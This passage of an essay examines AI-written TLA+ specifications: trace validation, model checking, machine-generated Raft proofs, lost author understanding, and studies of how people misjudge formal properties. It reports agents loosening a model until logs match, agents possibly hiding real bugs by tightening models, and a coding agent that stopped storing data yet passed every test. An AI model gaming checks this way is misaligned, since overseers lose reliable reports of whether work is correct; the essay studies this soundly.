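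The result depends on what the programmer logs. If the log contained only the stock, it would read 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The model allows this sequence when one caller buys the item and the other is refused, so TLC would accept the log even though the code sold the item twice. MongoDB's engineers worried about incomplete logs for this reason when they tried the method in 2020.

Whether the logs show a mismatch also depends on which runs the programmer records. If the tests make one purchase after another, the second caller always finds the shop empty, and every log matches the model even though the race remains in the code. In one run of SysMoBench, an action of the read-write mutex had no windows because the test never used that part of the code. Finding recordings that cover more of the code is an unsolved problem, according to SIGOPS.

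The model and the code may also represent the same thing at different levels of detail. SysMoBench reduces a server's log to its length and the term of its last entry. A log with terms 1, 1, 2 and a log with terms 1, 2, 2 both become (3, 2). But a Raft server receiving new entries may have to check the term of a middle entry, and it would then treat the two logs differently. The researchers relax the comparison by hand in such cases and have no general rule for it.

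Preparing the code also takes work. Adding etcd to SysMoBench took one of the researchers four days, and most of the effort in adding a system goes into making it log its steps. Helwer considers processing the logs a large investment and finds it surprisingly difficult to decide when the code should log an event. In the shop, if a programmer logs a sale before the database has carried it out, the log may show events in an order that never occurred.

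### When an agent repairs its own model

Specula's agents do this preparation themselves. While writing the model, they note where in the code each action comes from. They then insert logging at these places, run the system and have TLC replay the logs. If a log does not match the model, they must correct either the model or the logging. Cheng and colleagues report that Specula had to repair its models for all 48 systems and its logging code for 33.

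An agent that has to make a specification match a log can do so by making the specification too permissive. If a specification of an election lets any server vote for any candidate, it will accept every recorded election, including those in which the servers followed the rules. Trace validation cannot detect this, because it checks only that the specification allows what the code did.

Specula therefore also checks every repaired model against the protocol's invariants. In its model of the Raft implementation in Kudu, a storage system, an agent made the model match a trace by letting a follower replace the end of its log whenever entries arrived. The real code does this only if the entries conflict. The repaired model passed trace validation, but it allowed a delayed message to erase an entry that the servers had already committed. TLC reported the violation, and the agent found the right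 repair.

Combining trace validation with invariant checking works well for catching a model that allows too much behavior, provided some invariant rules out the extra behavior. It is less reliable when an agent mistakes a real bug for an error in the model. Cheng and colleagues admit that agents often have difficulty telling the two apart, since both show up as a violated invariant. If the agent tightens the model to exclude the bad state, trace validation is supposed to reject the change, but it can do so only if a recorded run enters that state. A race that almost never occurs may not have been recorded, in which case the tightened model passes both checks.

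### MongoDB and Datadog

MongoDB's article describes two experiments from 2020. One applied trace validation to the database server, using an existing specification of how servers learn which writes are committed. Two engineers chose about 300 of the server's tests, added a randomized test, and ran them all on groups of three servers. A script merged the logs and translated the result into TLA+.

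The engineers gave up after ten weeks without getting the logs to match the specification. They had spent a month just on getting a consistent snapshot of a server's variables while many threads were running. The specification was also too simple, because it treated a change of leader as one step, while in the code the old leader steps down before a new one takes over. The engineers knew this and tried to hide the difference in their script, but they later concluded that they should have changed the specification. The experiment found a mismatch they already knew about and left open whether the server otherwise conformed.

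The other experiment worked in the opposite direction, generating tests from a model. It used a database for mobile devices, whose users can change the same data at the same time. The software merges conflicting changes according to fixed rules, and all devices must end up with the same data. The engineer Max Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating the 21 rules for arrays from about 1,000 lines of C++ into TLA+. For three participants who each make one change to a three-element array, TLC found 30,184 states and 4,913 complete behaviours. Hirschhorn turned each behaviour into a test that made the C++ code perform the same changes and compared the results.

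These tests exercised every branch of the code, whereas the team's handwritten tests had covered 21% and millions of runs with random inputs had covered 92%. This is strong evidence that the code and the model agreed within the chosen limits, but it does not extend to longer arrays, further changes by the same participant or the operations that Hirschhorn left out.

MongoDB's article also mentions a successful project similar to the one that failed. Engineers working on the Confidential Consortium Framework wrote new specifications for an existing C++ program and spent months making the two match. They found several bugs and now check conformance continuously.

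Engineers at Datadog, a monitoring software company, used formal models when designing Courier, a system that several Datadog products rely on. Datadog's *How We Use Formal Modeling, Lightweight Simulations, and Chaos Testing* noted that such models validate the design and not the implementation, and that somebody has to keep them up to date. The company has since built FETCh, a tool that continuously compares the behaviour of its production systems with TLA+ specifications. Couvrat (2026) reports in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* that FETCh exposed a subtle bug that conventional tests had missed.

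Continuously checking production logs against the specification covers combinations of load, delay and failure that no test author thought of. It also detects when a code change makes the specification obsolete. But it can find a bug only after the bug has occurred, when it may already have affected customers.

### Two Raft libraries in November 2026

The Antithesis study of the Raft libraries from etcd and HashiCorp is the most ambitious attempt so far to connect proof and code. Claude Fable 5.2 inferred the models, while Padhye and Wayne chose the features, reviewed the safety properties, and had to make one refinement by hand.

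They then alternated between three activities. TLC searched the models for violations, Antithesis ran the libraries in a simulation with network failures and compared the runs with the models, and the proof attempts showed where a model was still wrong or incomplete. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in a model.

The models contain much that a model copied from the Raft paper would lack. Both cover trial votes before an election, snapshots of old data and transfers of leadership. The etcd model also covers changes to the group of servers, where the library deliberately departs from the paper. The proofs establish Raft's central safety properties, including that each term has at most one leader and that all servers execute the same commands in the same order.

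The proofs concern the models, and only test runs connect those models to the code. That the code matches the models therefore remains unproved. The simulation tries many more orders of events than ordinary tests, but not all of them. The proofs and tests also don't cover features that Padhye and Wayne left out, such as membership changes in HashiCorp's library.

The third gap is liveness. Of the three bugs that Lim, Primi and Padhye described in HashiCorp's library, two violate liveness. In one, a server that loses its leadership during a transfer never clears the flag that marks the transfer as in progress. If the other servers later re-elect it, it refuses every request until somebody restarts it. No server executes a wrong command, so a proof of safety cannot exclude this bug.

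The models will also need updating when the libraries change. The etcd project's existing TLA+ model, designed for trace validation, was out of date. Specula had produced models of both libraries, but when the study appeared, agents on the leaderboard of Cheng and colleagues' TLAPS-Bench had not yet proved them.

### A faithful model of faulty code

Suppose the shop's programmer responds to the failed log by splitting the model's `Confirm` into a comparison and a write. The model now matches the code and accepts every log, including the one with the double sale. If `Conserved` is among the properties, TLC reports the double sale and the programmer can fix the code. If the only property is `NeverNegative`, the check passes, as it did for the original design, even though the model now contains the code's bug.

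Conformance therefore shows what the code does, but not whether the code should do it. *SysMoBench* likewise notes that a model of a system need not capture the requirements of its design. When a model conforms to the code but violates a property, either the code or the property is wrong, and more recordings cannot show which. An agent that derives both the model and the properties from the code is especially likely to conclude that the property is wrong. It may interpret the double sale in the logs as a deliberate choice to accept orders for out-of-stock items, as some shops do.

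Hirschhorn's translation for MongoDB reproduced a bug from the C++ code in TLA+. If one participant swapped two elements of an array while another moved an element, the merge rules called each other forever. TLC crashed, and Hirschhorn confirmed that the C++ code had the same problem. The team then withdrew the swap operation.

This fault was easy to notice because it crashed the checker. A rule that made every device drop the same element would not have crashed it, and the devices would still have ended up with the same data, which was the property TLC checked. The generated tests would have used the shortened array as the expected result and failed once somebody corrected the rule in the code.

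## What an author fails to learn when the language model does the specifying

Suppose an agent writes a specification of the shop that has none of the faults described so far. Its properties are strong, its model matches the code, and TLC finds no error. The owner has read only the summary and has not done the work of writing a specification. Lamport has long argued that people learn a great deal from that work.

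### Writing as a test of understanding

Lamport told Quanta Magazine in 2022, "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, he argues that people who understand something can explain it clearly in writing, and that until they have done so they don't know whether they understand it.

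His examples come from his own programs. He once needed to find the connected components of a graph, which are the groups of points that link to one another. He made a few changes to a standard algorithm that seemed simple, but getting them right took him a full day with TLA+. For a program that formats TLA+ text, he wrote six alignment rules in precise prose. He found them much easier to understand and debug than 850 lines of code, and they later made it easy to add a feature.

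Lamport also says in the article that the main reason to make a specification formal is to check it with tools, which cannot find design errors in prose. Engineers usually start writing formal specifications for that reason and notice only afterwards that the writing has improved their thinking. If an agent writes the specification, they can therefore get the checking they wanted and may never notice that they missed this other benefit.

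In *Teaching Concurrency*, Lamport says that engineers often start programming with only a vague idea of what a system should do. He considers Edsger Dijkstra's 1965 paper on mutual exclusion (the problem of keeping two processes from using a resource at once) a great contribution, more for stating the problem than for solving it.

### What the shop's author finds out

A first draft of the shop might contain only `stock` and `sold`. These two variables cannot represent a caller acting on an old stock count, so the author has to add `seen`. By adding it, the author learns that every caller holds a private copy of the stock count, which can go out of date and cause the double sale.

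The author also has to decide what happens in a single step. The repaired `Confirm` compares and writes in one step, and anyone who writes that line has a reason to ask whether the database does the same. Even for the two-line program in *Teaching Concurrency*, Lamport adds that each read and write of x is atomic, meaning nothing else can happen during it.

Some assumptions appear nowhere in the text. The shop's model has no step for a delivery, a clerk's correction to the count or a restored backup, which amounts to assuming that only purchases change the stock. An author who has listed the steps one by one has at least had a chance to notice which are missing.

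An author can write and check a specification by hand without knowing why it works. TLC does not require an inductive invariant, and Lamport was wrong about the inductive invariants in three of his old specifications. The author learns why the specification works by working out why each step preserves the invariant, as in the argument for the repaired shop.

### When a delivery arrives

Suppose the owner wants to accept deliveries, and the agent adds a step that raises the stock by one. TLC reports that `Conserved` is false, because after a delivery the stock is 2 and nothing has been sold. The one-step run is easy to follow, but it doesn't show whether the design, the model or the property needs to change.

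Here the property is out of date. The 1 in `stock + sold = 1` stood for the number of items the shop had ever received. Someone who knows this adds a variable, `delivered`, which starts at 1 and rises with each delivery:

```
Conserved == stock + sold = delivered
```

Someone who doesn't know it might accept `stock + sold >= 1`, which also removes the error but still allows the double sale. TLC would therefore miss the double sale if a programmer later deleted the comparison in `Confirm` to make purchases faster. It would also miss a new fault in which a caller reads a stock of 1, a delivery raises the stock to 2, and the caller's confirmation then writes 0, so the delivered item disappears from the records. The equation with `delivered` rules out both faults.

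Experts miss assumptions too. While preparing TLAPS-Bench, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications. One was in a model of MongoDB's distributed transactions, which should guarantee that each transaction reads from a single consistent snapshot of the data. The model let one transaction go through two routers with different read times, which broke the guarantee. Model checking had not revealed this because the configuration checked had only one router.

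That configuration also set several options, including one that kept the model from ignoring write conflicts. These look like technical settings in a TLC configuration file, but for the proof, Cheng and colleagues had to state them as assumptions of the theorem. Someone who left the settings to an agent has to open a second file to learn that the result depends on them, which an author who chose them would already know.

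### Naur's theory of the program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further than Lamport. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge, which he called their theory of the program. He considered the code, the documentation and any specifications secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify its design, and see how best to change the program when the world changes.

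In one of his cases, the developers of a compiler gave the annotated code and extensive design notes to a second group that wanted to extend the compiler to a larger language. The second group was highly motivated, but several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have ruined the design. The original developers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. About ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without their advice, the original structure was still visible but no longer did any good.

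Another case is a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. The groups that operated individual installations had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly ran into difficulties that those programmers could easily resolve.

These are anecdotes, some second-hand, and Naur makes no controlled comparison. His claim that nobody can rebuild the theory from documentation alone now looks too strong. Claude Fable 5.2 recovered much of the design of two Raft libraries from their code, although people still had to review and correct the result. An inductive invariant records part of the theory, such as why the shop never sells its item twice, but not why the owner would rather refuse a late caller than put them on a waiting list.

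### A client who delegated to a person

Companies delegated specifications before language models could write them. *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again* (Helwer, July 2025) describes several such contracts. The clients did not know TLA+ and did not want their developers to spend time learning it. They hired Helwer for one to three months to specify a distributed system, and expected an audit of the design and a specification they could use later.

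The team did get the audit. At regular meetings Helwer asked what the system should do in a particular situation, and often they had not thought about it. The list of problems and design changes grew from week to week.

The specification itself was much less useful to them. For instance, the developers asked why it did not model retries, and Helwer's answer that the network model already covered retries did not satisfy them. In a common network model, every message goes into a set and stays there, so a server may receive it once, several times or never. Sending the same message again adds nothing to the set. A developer who doesn't see this cannot tell a deliberate simplification from an omission.

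By the end of the contract, Helwer understood the system better than anyone on the team. The client kept a final email with the findings and a specification that Helwer suspects nobody ever opened again, though he did not check. He has decided to take no more contracts of this kind. He mentions Wayne's alternative of writing the specification together with one of the client's developers.

A client can still question an agent a year later, which is an advantage over a contractor. But Helwer, a contractor, had to ask the developers what they wanted, and they valued those questions more than any other part of the work. If an agent settles such questions from the code, the client may get a specification without the conversations that made Helwer's contracts worth paying for.

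### Experiments on delegated programming

Researchers have tested what people learn when AI does part of their programming. The experiments that measured understanding concern code, so they give only indirect evidence about specifications. The study closest to specifications is *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (Carreira, Silva and colleagues, 2025), in which master's students in a formal methods course solved one Dafny problem with ChatGPT and another without it. They did significantly better with ChatGPT, especially if they wrote good prompts, but this result doesn't show what they could do afterwards without help.

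Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several activities at once that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The assistant did not make the developers significantly faster, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

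Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
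| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning. Still, the table is not evidence that people learn nothing whenever AI writes the code.

The largest gap between the two main groups was in debugging. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. In TLA+, a counterexample from TLC gives the author this kind of practice. An agent that runs TLC in a loop reads the counterexample and repairs the specification before its user sees either. The user probably learns less as a result, though nobody in this study used TLC.

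Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page, then tested how well they understood their own code. One group had an agent that edited their files, while the other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced more accurate pages in less time but answered far fewer questions about their code correctly (a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations, p < 0.002). Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but still scored below the chatbot group's average.

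All the students then had 20 minutes to add three features with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did slightly better because they started from better code, which can make up for poor understanding on a short task. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the quality of the starting code, the agent's users did worse.

Other studies suggest the same. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT regarded 44.6% of their submitted code as their own, compared with 80.8% for students who had worked without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles, which may resemble reasoning about invariants more than web pages do. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, though they may have already differed from those who didn't ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026)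 reviews the field and finds that assistance repeatedly improves immediate results while later unassisted ability stays flat or falls, depending heavily on how the interaction is designed. It does not conclude that AI is eroding skills in general.

### Trusting a proof nobody has read

Even if authors learn less, they may not need what they miss. If a trusted program has checked the proof, a person arguably has to understand only what was proved, just as drivers rely on bridges without being able to repeat the engineer's calculations. Helwer took this position in August 2026 on generated proofs that nobody can follow, a year after he had regretted taking his understanding away from his clients.

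The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because the clients needed to understand their design, whereas a proof consists largely of tedious steps that teach little about it. In the same post, Helwer writes that more powerful methods have existed since the 1990s, but engineers kept using model checkers that visit one state at a time because any software engineer can understand such a search and adjust a model that takes too long. He doubts that this alone will keep these tools relevant, but thinks they will remain valuable to people who want to think clearly about a design.

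The Raft proofs in *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (April 2026) show how people and machines can divide this work. In earlier research, people had found a candidate inductive invariant for an abstract version of Raft. It consists of twelve lemmas, including that each term has at most one leader and that every committed entry is on a quorum of servers. TLAPS could not verify the invariant automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote proofs that every step preserves each lemma, which would once have taken a capable graduate student months. It needed at most 30 to 40 minutes of thinking per lemma, and the file grew from 296 lines to about 1,720.

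An engineer could learn why the protocol works from the twelve lemmas and let TLAPS check the other 1,400 lines. But people had found those lemmas, and Raft is among the most thoroughly studied protocols. In TLAPS-Bench, published in November, agents had to find the invariants themselves. They often can, since the best result was proofs of 31 of 70 hard properties. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all 15 properties of FLASH, a protocol that keeps processors' caches consistent. For etcd's Raft, it proved that each term has at most one leader but not that committed entries are durable. Most failed attempts ended with an incomplete proof because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had not connected its lemmas to the property.

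Some of the invariants that agents find are easy to explain. GPT-5.6 Terra tried to prove that ZooKeeper has at most one active leader per epoch, and failed after writing about 13,000 lines on messages, transactions and synchronization. GPT-6 Astra treated recorded votes and certain acknowledgements still in transit as the same thing, a claim that a server supports a leader. It then showed that every step preserves these claims, which was enough for the proof, and a person can follow the argument.

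An invariant can also be valid without explaining why a design works. The repaired shop with two callers and no refusals has eight reachable states. A formula that just lists them is inductive, because the shop starts in one of them and every step from one of these states leads to another. The formula implies that the shop sells at most one item, but it doesn't show why, and it is useless for three callers. In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport makes a related point about proofs that use history variables, which record what has already happened. He thinks such proofs miss the real reason a program works, because its next step depends only on its current state. An author who has an agent produce an invariant therefore still needs to ask whether it explains the design.

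### Which invariants a person has to understand

Whether a person can leave the inductive invariant to the proof system depends on what they have to do with the specification:

| Task | Property | Assumptions | Inductive invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying the design | Needed | Needed | Not needed if the proof system is sound |
| Changing the design | Needed, since the change may alter it | Needed, since the change may break them | Needed to plan a change or repair a failed proof |
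| Responding to an incident | Needed to recognise the failure | Needed to find what the model left out | Very useful for locating the first wrong step |

For certification, the opposing view is right. Someone who certifies the shop has to know that it promises `sold <= 1` and that only purchases change the stock, but can leave TLAPS to check that every step preserves `stock + sold = 1`. Reading the proof would add little, and a person checking thousands of lines would probably make more mistakes than the proof system.

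Maintenance is less clear-cut. An agent can try to prove the property again after every change, and if it succeeds, the maintainer doesn't need to know how. If it fails, the new design may be wrong, the old invariant may no longer fit, or the agent may have stopped before finding a proof. When TLC finds a violation, by contrast, it prints a run that violates the property. *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* still favours model checking for practical work, partly because it is easier to repeat after a change. A maintainer who knows the main invariant can also reject a bad idea before anyone builds it, such as the refund that put the item back in stock before correcting the sales count.

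Suppose the certified shop sells its item twice. If the proof is valid, the real shop must have done something the model excludes. According to the logs, a nightly import from the warehouse set the stock back to 1 after the first sale, and the next morning another caller read the stock and bought the item. The property `sold <= 1` became false only with that second purchase, in which the shop's code did nothing wrong. The import had already changed the sum of stock and sold several hours earlier. Someone who knows the invariant would find the import at once by looking for the first entry where the sum is wrong.

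An agent could run the same search if the invariant is recorded, so the case for knowing it by heart depends on how quickly someone has to act and whether the agent is available. The evidence from practice is thin. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said that deep knowledge of the code helps them fix production problems faster, but this is their impression, not a measurement.

Nobody needs to know every clause. In the shop, the proof needs the clause `seen[c] > 0`, but a maintainer can look it up. People do need to know the link between stock and sales, because they rely on it when they propose refunds, accept deliveries or trace a double sale. In etcd's elections, the corresponding fact is that any two quorums share a voter. Cheng and colleagues hope that specifications and proofs will become a lasting record of a system's design. Helwer's clients had such a record, but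 developers who never learned to read it could not use it.

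## How accurately people judge specifications by reading them

The shop's owner can read the properties in an agent's specification before accepting it. Most are short. `NeverNegative` is a single comparison, and any programmer can see what it forbids, but it is harder to notice that it allows the double sale. When researchers tested people on both skills, they were considerably worse at judging whether a formula rules out everything it should than at saying what it means.

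### A game of capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested judgment with signal temporal logic, a language for properties with time limits, such as "the robot reaches the goal within 30 steps". Participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. A specification limited the plans blue could follow, and participants chose one of three answers:

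- **Valid:** every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- **Impossible:** no plan satisfies the specification.
- **Allows a loss:** at least one plan satisfies the specification and loses.

Suppose the specification requires blue to have the flag by step 10 and be home by step 20. Blue can win by walking around a red player, but a plan that sends blue straight into that player's reach may also satisfy the specification. If so, the specification is too weak, because it allows blue to lose.

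The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and members of formal methods research groups. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each judged a random 30 of 60 cases and earned a bonus for every correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, so the average participant did somewhat better than chance. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50% without finding any faults.

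Participants also had a strong bias towards accepting, which the average doesn't show. They accepted specifications much more often than they rejected them, both when the specification was valid and when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who read `NeverNegative` this way would picture a caller buying the item, see the stock go from 1 to 0, and approve.

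Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28).

The format of the specification made no significant difference either. Each case showed it as a formula, as indented English text with words in place of every symbol, or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text but were not detectably more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the low scores.

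In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to make people think harder. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a simpler game as either "valid" or "invalid". One group only read the specifications. Before answering, the others had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification if they thought it valid, or one losing path if they thought it invalid. For half of these people, a program checked that the paths obeyed the specification.

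Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The readers scored 62% and the two drawing groups 66% and 67%. The difference was not significant, although drawing took about twice as long. People who wrongly accepted an invalid specification had usually drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the formula well enough to draw winning paths, but those examples could not rule out a losing one.

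One participant imagined a robot that wanted to get caught and asked whether the specification would stop it. The shop's owner could likewise ask how a dishonest shop might cheat a customer without violating any listed property.

### Reading formulas and writing them

People also make mistakes about what a formula means. Two of the researchers behind *Little Tricky Logic* heard a roboticist explain linear temporal logic (LTL) incorrectly at a colloquium, and nobody in the audience objected, though they had some knowledge of the subject. Like TLA+, LTL has the operators "always" and "eventually", but it also has "next" and "until".

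Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) collected likely misunderstandings of linear temporal logic (LTL) from 90 students, who wrote questions for one another. They then tested 57 other students, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants translated between formulas and English in both directions, and decided whether particular sequences of states satisfied a formula. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports later tests that used similar questions with other groups, some of whom also worked with a version of LTL for behaviours that end.

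| Participants | Errors when reading a formula | Errors when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Follow-up: 31 beginners before their first lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| Follow-up: 24 beginners after the lecture | 39% | 63% |
| Follow-up: 24 respondents from a research symposium | 20% | 34% |

Every group made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. This favours having a language model write the formulas and a person read them, provided the model writes them better than the person would. But someone who misreads 15% of formulas has only about a 20% chance of reading all ten formulas in a specification correctly, if the errors are independent. Ordinary properties may cause fewer errors, because the researchers chose questions that had already misled people.

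The most common writing error was leaving out "always", which made the formula restrict only one state. The same mistake is possible in TLA+. If an author lists `sold <= 1` as a temporal property in TLC's configuration file without `[]`, TLC checks it only in the starting state, so the specification of the shop that sells its item twice passes.

Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud misunderstood "until". "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but these students thought the red light could stay on forever. TLA+ has no "until" operator, but an author can still confuse allowing an event with requiring it.

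Some errors produced properties that were too weak. Asked to specify that a red light is on in exactly one state, four of the researchers wrote that it is on at some point and never again afterwards, which also allows the light to flash several times before that point. Other participants took "whenever red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after" to mean that red blinks forever, overlooking that the formula also holds if the light never comes on.

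Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about sequences of states and again found signs that people had more trouble recognising a violation than a match.

### Earlier experiments with Z

Psychological experiments on formal specifications began with Z, an older notation based on logic and set theory. In *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) found that many of the errors people make with "if" and "not" in everyday language recur when a specification states the logic explicitly.

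The same researchers' *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* reports a pilot study in which every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. A second reviewer may not catch such errors, because both can misread the formula in the same way.

Their main experiments involved 120 people, all with some knowledge of Z and training in logic. One task gave a rule for a nuclear reactor: if the coolant is too hot, the status is not "OK". Participants were told that the status was not "OK" and asked what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the rule allows other causes, but on some problems of this type up to 45% of participants drew a conclusion anyway.

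In that experiment, accuracy was 90% for realistic subjects such as reactors and 79% for abstract shapes and colours. In the other experiments, the abstract version was often easier, so a familiar subject does not reliably prevent reading errors.

The form of a rule can affect how accurately people reason from it. Suppose a missile's specification contains the rule "if the missile is not at its target, it reports a miss". A report of a hit then implies that the missile is at its target, but the reader has to reason backwards to see this. The equivalent rule "if it reports a hit, it is at its target" states this directly. A statistical model fitted to the experiment predicts that this rewording would reduce an expert's error rate from 4.4% to 0.5%. However, the model explained only 18% of the variation in the answers, and Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, calls it tentative.

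Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students answered 89% of questions about symbols correctly and 79% of those about implications, but only 66% when one implication contained another. They did worst on operations that did not cover every situation, answering 63% correctly. Before the refusal step was added, the repaired shop's `Confirm` was such an operation. It did not cover a caller whose stock count was out of date, so a reader had to notice that the case was missing.

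### Judging what a language model wrote

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) is the closest test of how accurately people judge AI-written specifications by reading them. In it, 86 Python programmers judged postconditions written by a language model. They correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

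This makes a programmer's approval weak evidence. Suppose a language model writes 200 postconditions, half of them correct, and a reader accepts 74 of the correct ones and 51 of the incorrect ones. Only 59% of the accepted postconditions are then correct, compared with 50% before anyone read them. For comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 26% of its own faulty Verus contracts, though on different tasks.

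The programmers tended to rate a postcondition as more complete if it could detect more bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18. Ten other developers thought aloud as they worked and often compared each clause with the documentation. A developer who does this can find that a clause sounds right and still miss an error in its logic.

Other studies asked for opinions about quality, which are less informative because they don't show what share of real errors a reader would find. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students trained in a specification language for C rated SpecSyn's specifications and the reference versions from 1 to 5, and the ratings did not differ significantly. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed scenarios that language models had derived from food-safety rules, and 61% of their comments pointed out possible problems.

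### An engineer reading about their own system

No published experiment appears to have measured how well engineers judge AI-written TLA+ specifications of their own systems. Siu and colleagues do not apply their 45% figure to real validation work, and there are good reasons to expect engineers to do better than their participants, most of whom had just learned both the logic and the game. Engineers know their system, can spend a day on a property, and can ask colleagues. In the Z experiment on conditional rules, people with more experience made fewer errors.

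The game was also easier than reviewing a real specification because the red players stood still and the rules defined exactly what counted as a loss. An engineer may first have to decide whether refusing a customer is a failure or a legitimate choice. Real specifications also spread a property's meaning over several definitions, so someone who reads only the line called `NoExploitAllowed` may miss that detection and blocking happen in the same step.

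TLC checks whether a property holds, so engineers need not trace each behaviour in their heads as the participants had to. But it cannot identify a missing property. A passed check may even make engineers more inclined to accept the specification, although nobody has tested this.

The percentages are therefore a poor guide to engineers' accuracy, but the tendency to overlook faults is more likely to apply to them. It appeared both in the capture-the-flag experiment and among the Python programmers, although the participants and notations differed. However, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference between valid and invalid specifications.

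### Why a plain-English paraphrase can repeat the error

Someone who cannot read TLA+ can ask the language model to explain each property. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain which part of a requirement each part of a formula expresses, so that people without training can judge the match. There seems to be no experiment on how often readers catch a wrong formula this way. The closest study, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), looked at how 125 students reviewed explanations of school mathematics problems, some with planted errors. A student can check such an explanation by solving the problem independently, but the shop's owner may have only the model's explanation to show what a formula means.

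Suppose the owner asks for a shop that never sells more than it has. The language model writes `stock >= 0` and explains it as "The shop never oversells." The owner approves the explanation because it restates the request. An accurate paraphrase, "The recorded stock never falls below zero", would give the owner a chance to ask about the sales count.

A language model can also misinterpret the formula. If it treats the formula for "red at some point and never again afterwards" as meaning "red exactly once", it will write that formula when asked for "red exactly once", then translate it back into "red exactly once". The translation matches the request, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

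Language models carry errors over from what they are given. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had them write specifications for faulty programs. In one setting, GPT-5.4-mini produced 17 specifications that followed the program's error and 12 that were merely too weak; in another, the numbers were 21 and 13. The study did not test paraphrases, but an agent that explains its own formula still has the faulty code and its earlier mistakes in its context.

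A separate language model that sees only the formula and its definitions cannot copy the owner's request. It could still infer the intended meaning from a name such as `NoExploitAllowed`, so it is safer to replace the names with neutral ones first. It may also make the same errors about the logic as the first model.

A program that translates symbols into English by fixed rules avoids both problems. But replacing every symbol with English did not measurably improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. For example, "red is on until green is on" may or may not mean that green must eventually come on. Even a perfect paraphrase of `stock >= 0` omits the double sale. The owner would probably find it easier to judge a concrete run in which two callers buy the same item.

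## Stating intent by hand before the language model writes

The shop's owner can write down what the shop should do before seeing any formula, then compare the specification with that description. This can reveal errors that the language model's own paraphrase may repeat.

The statement of intent has to include things that seem too obvious to mention. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed all the tests.

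### The intent gap

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it. Language models write code faster than people can review it, and the code looks right, which makes its errors harder to spot than those in handwritten code.

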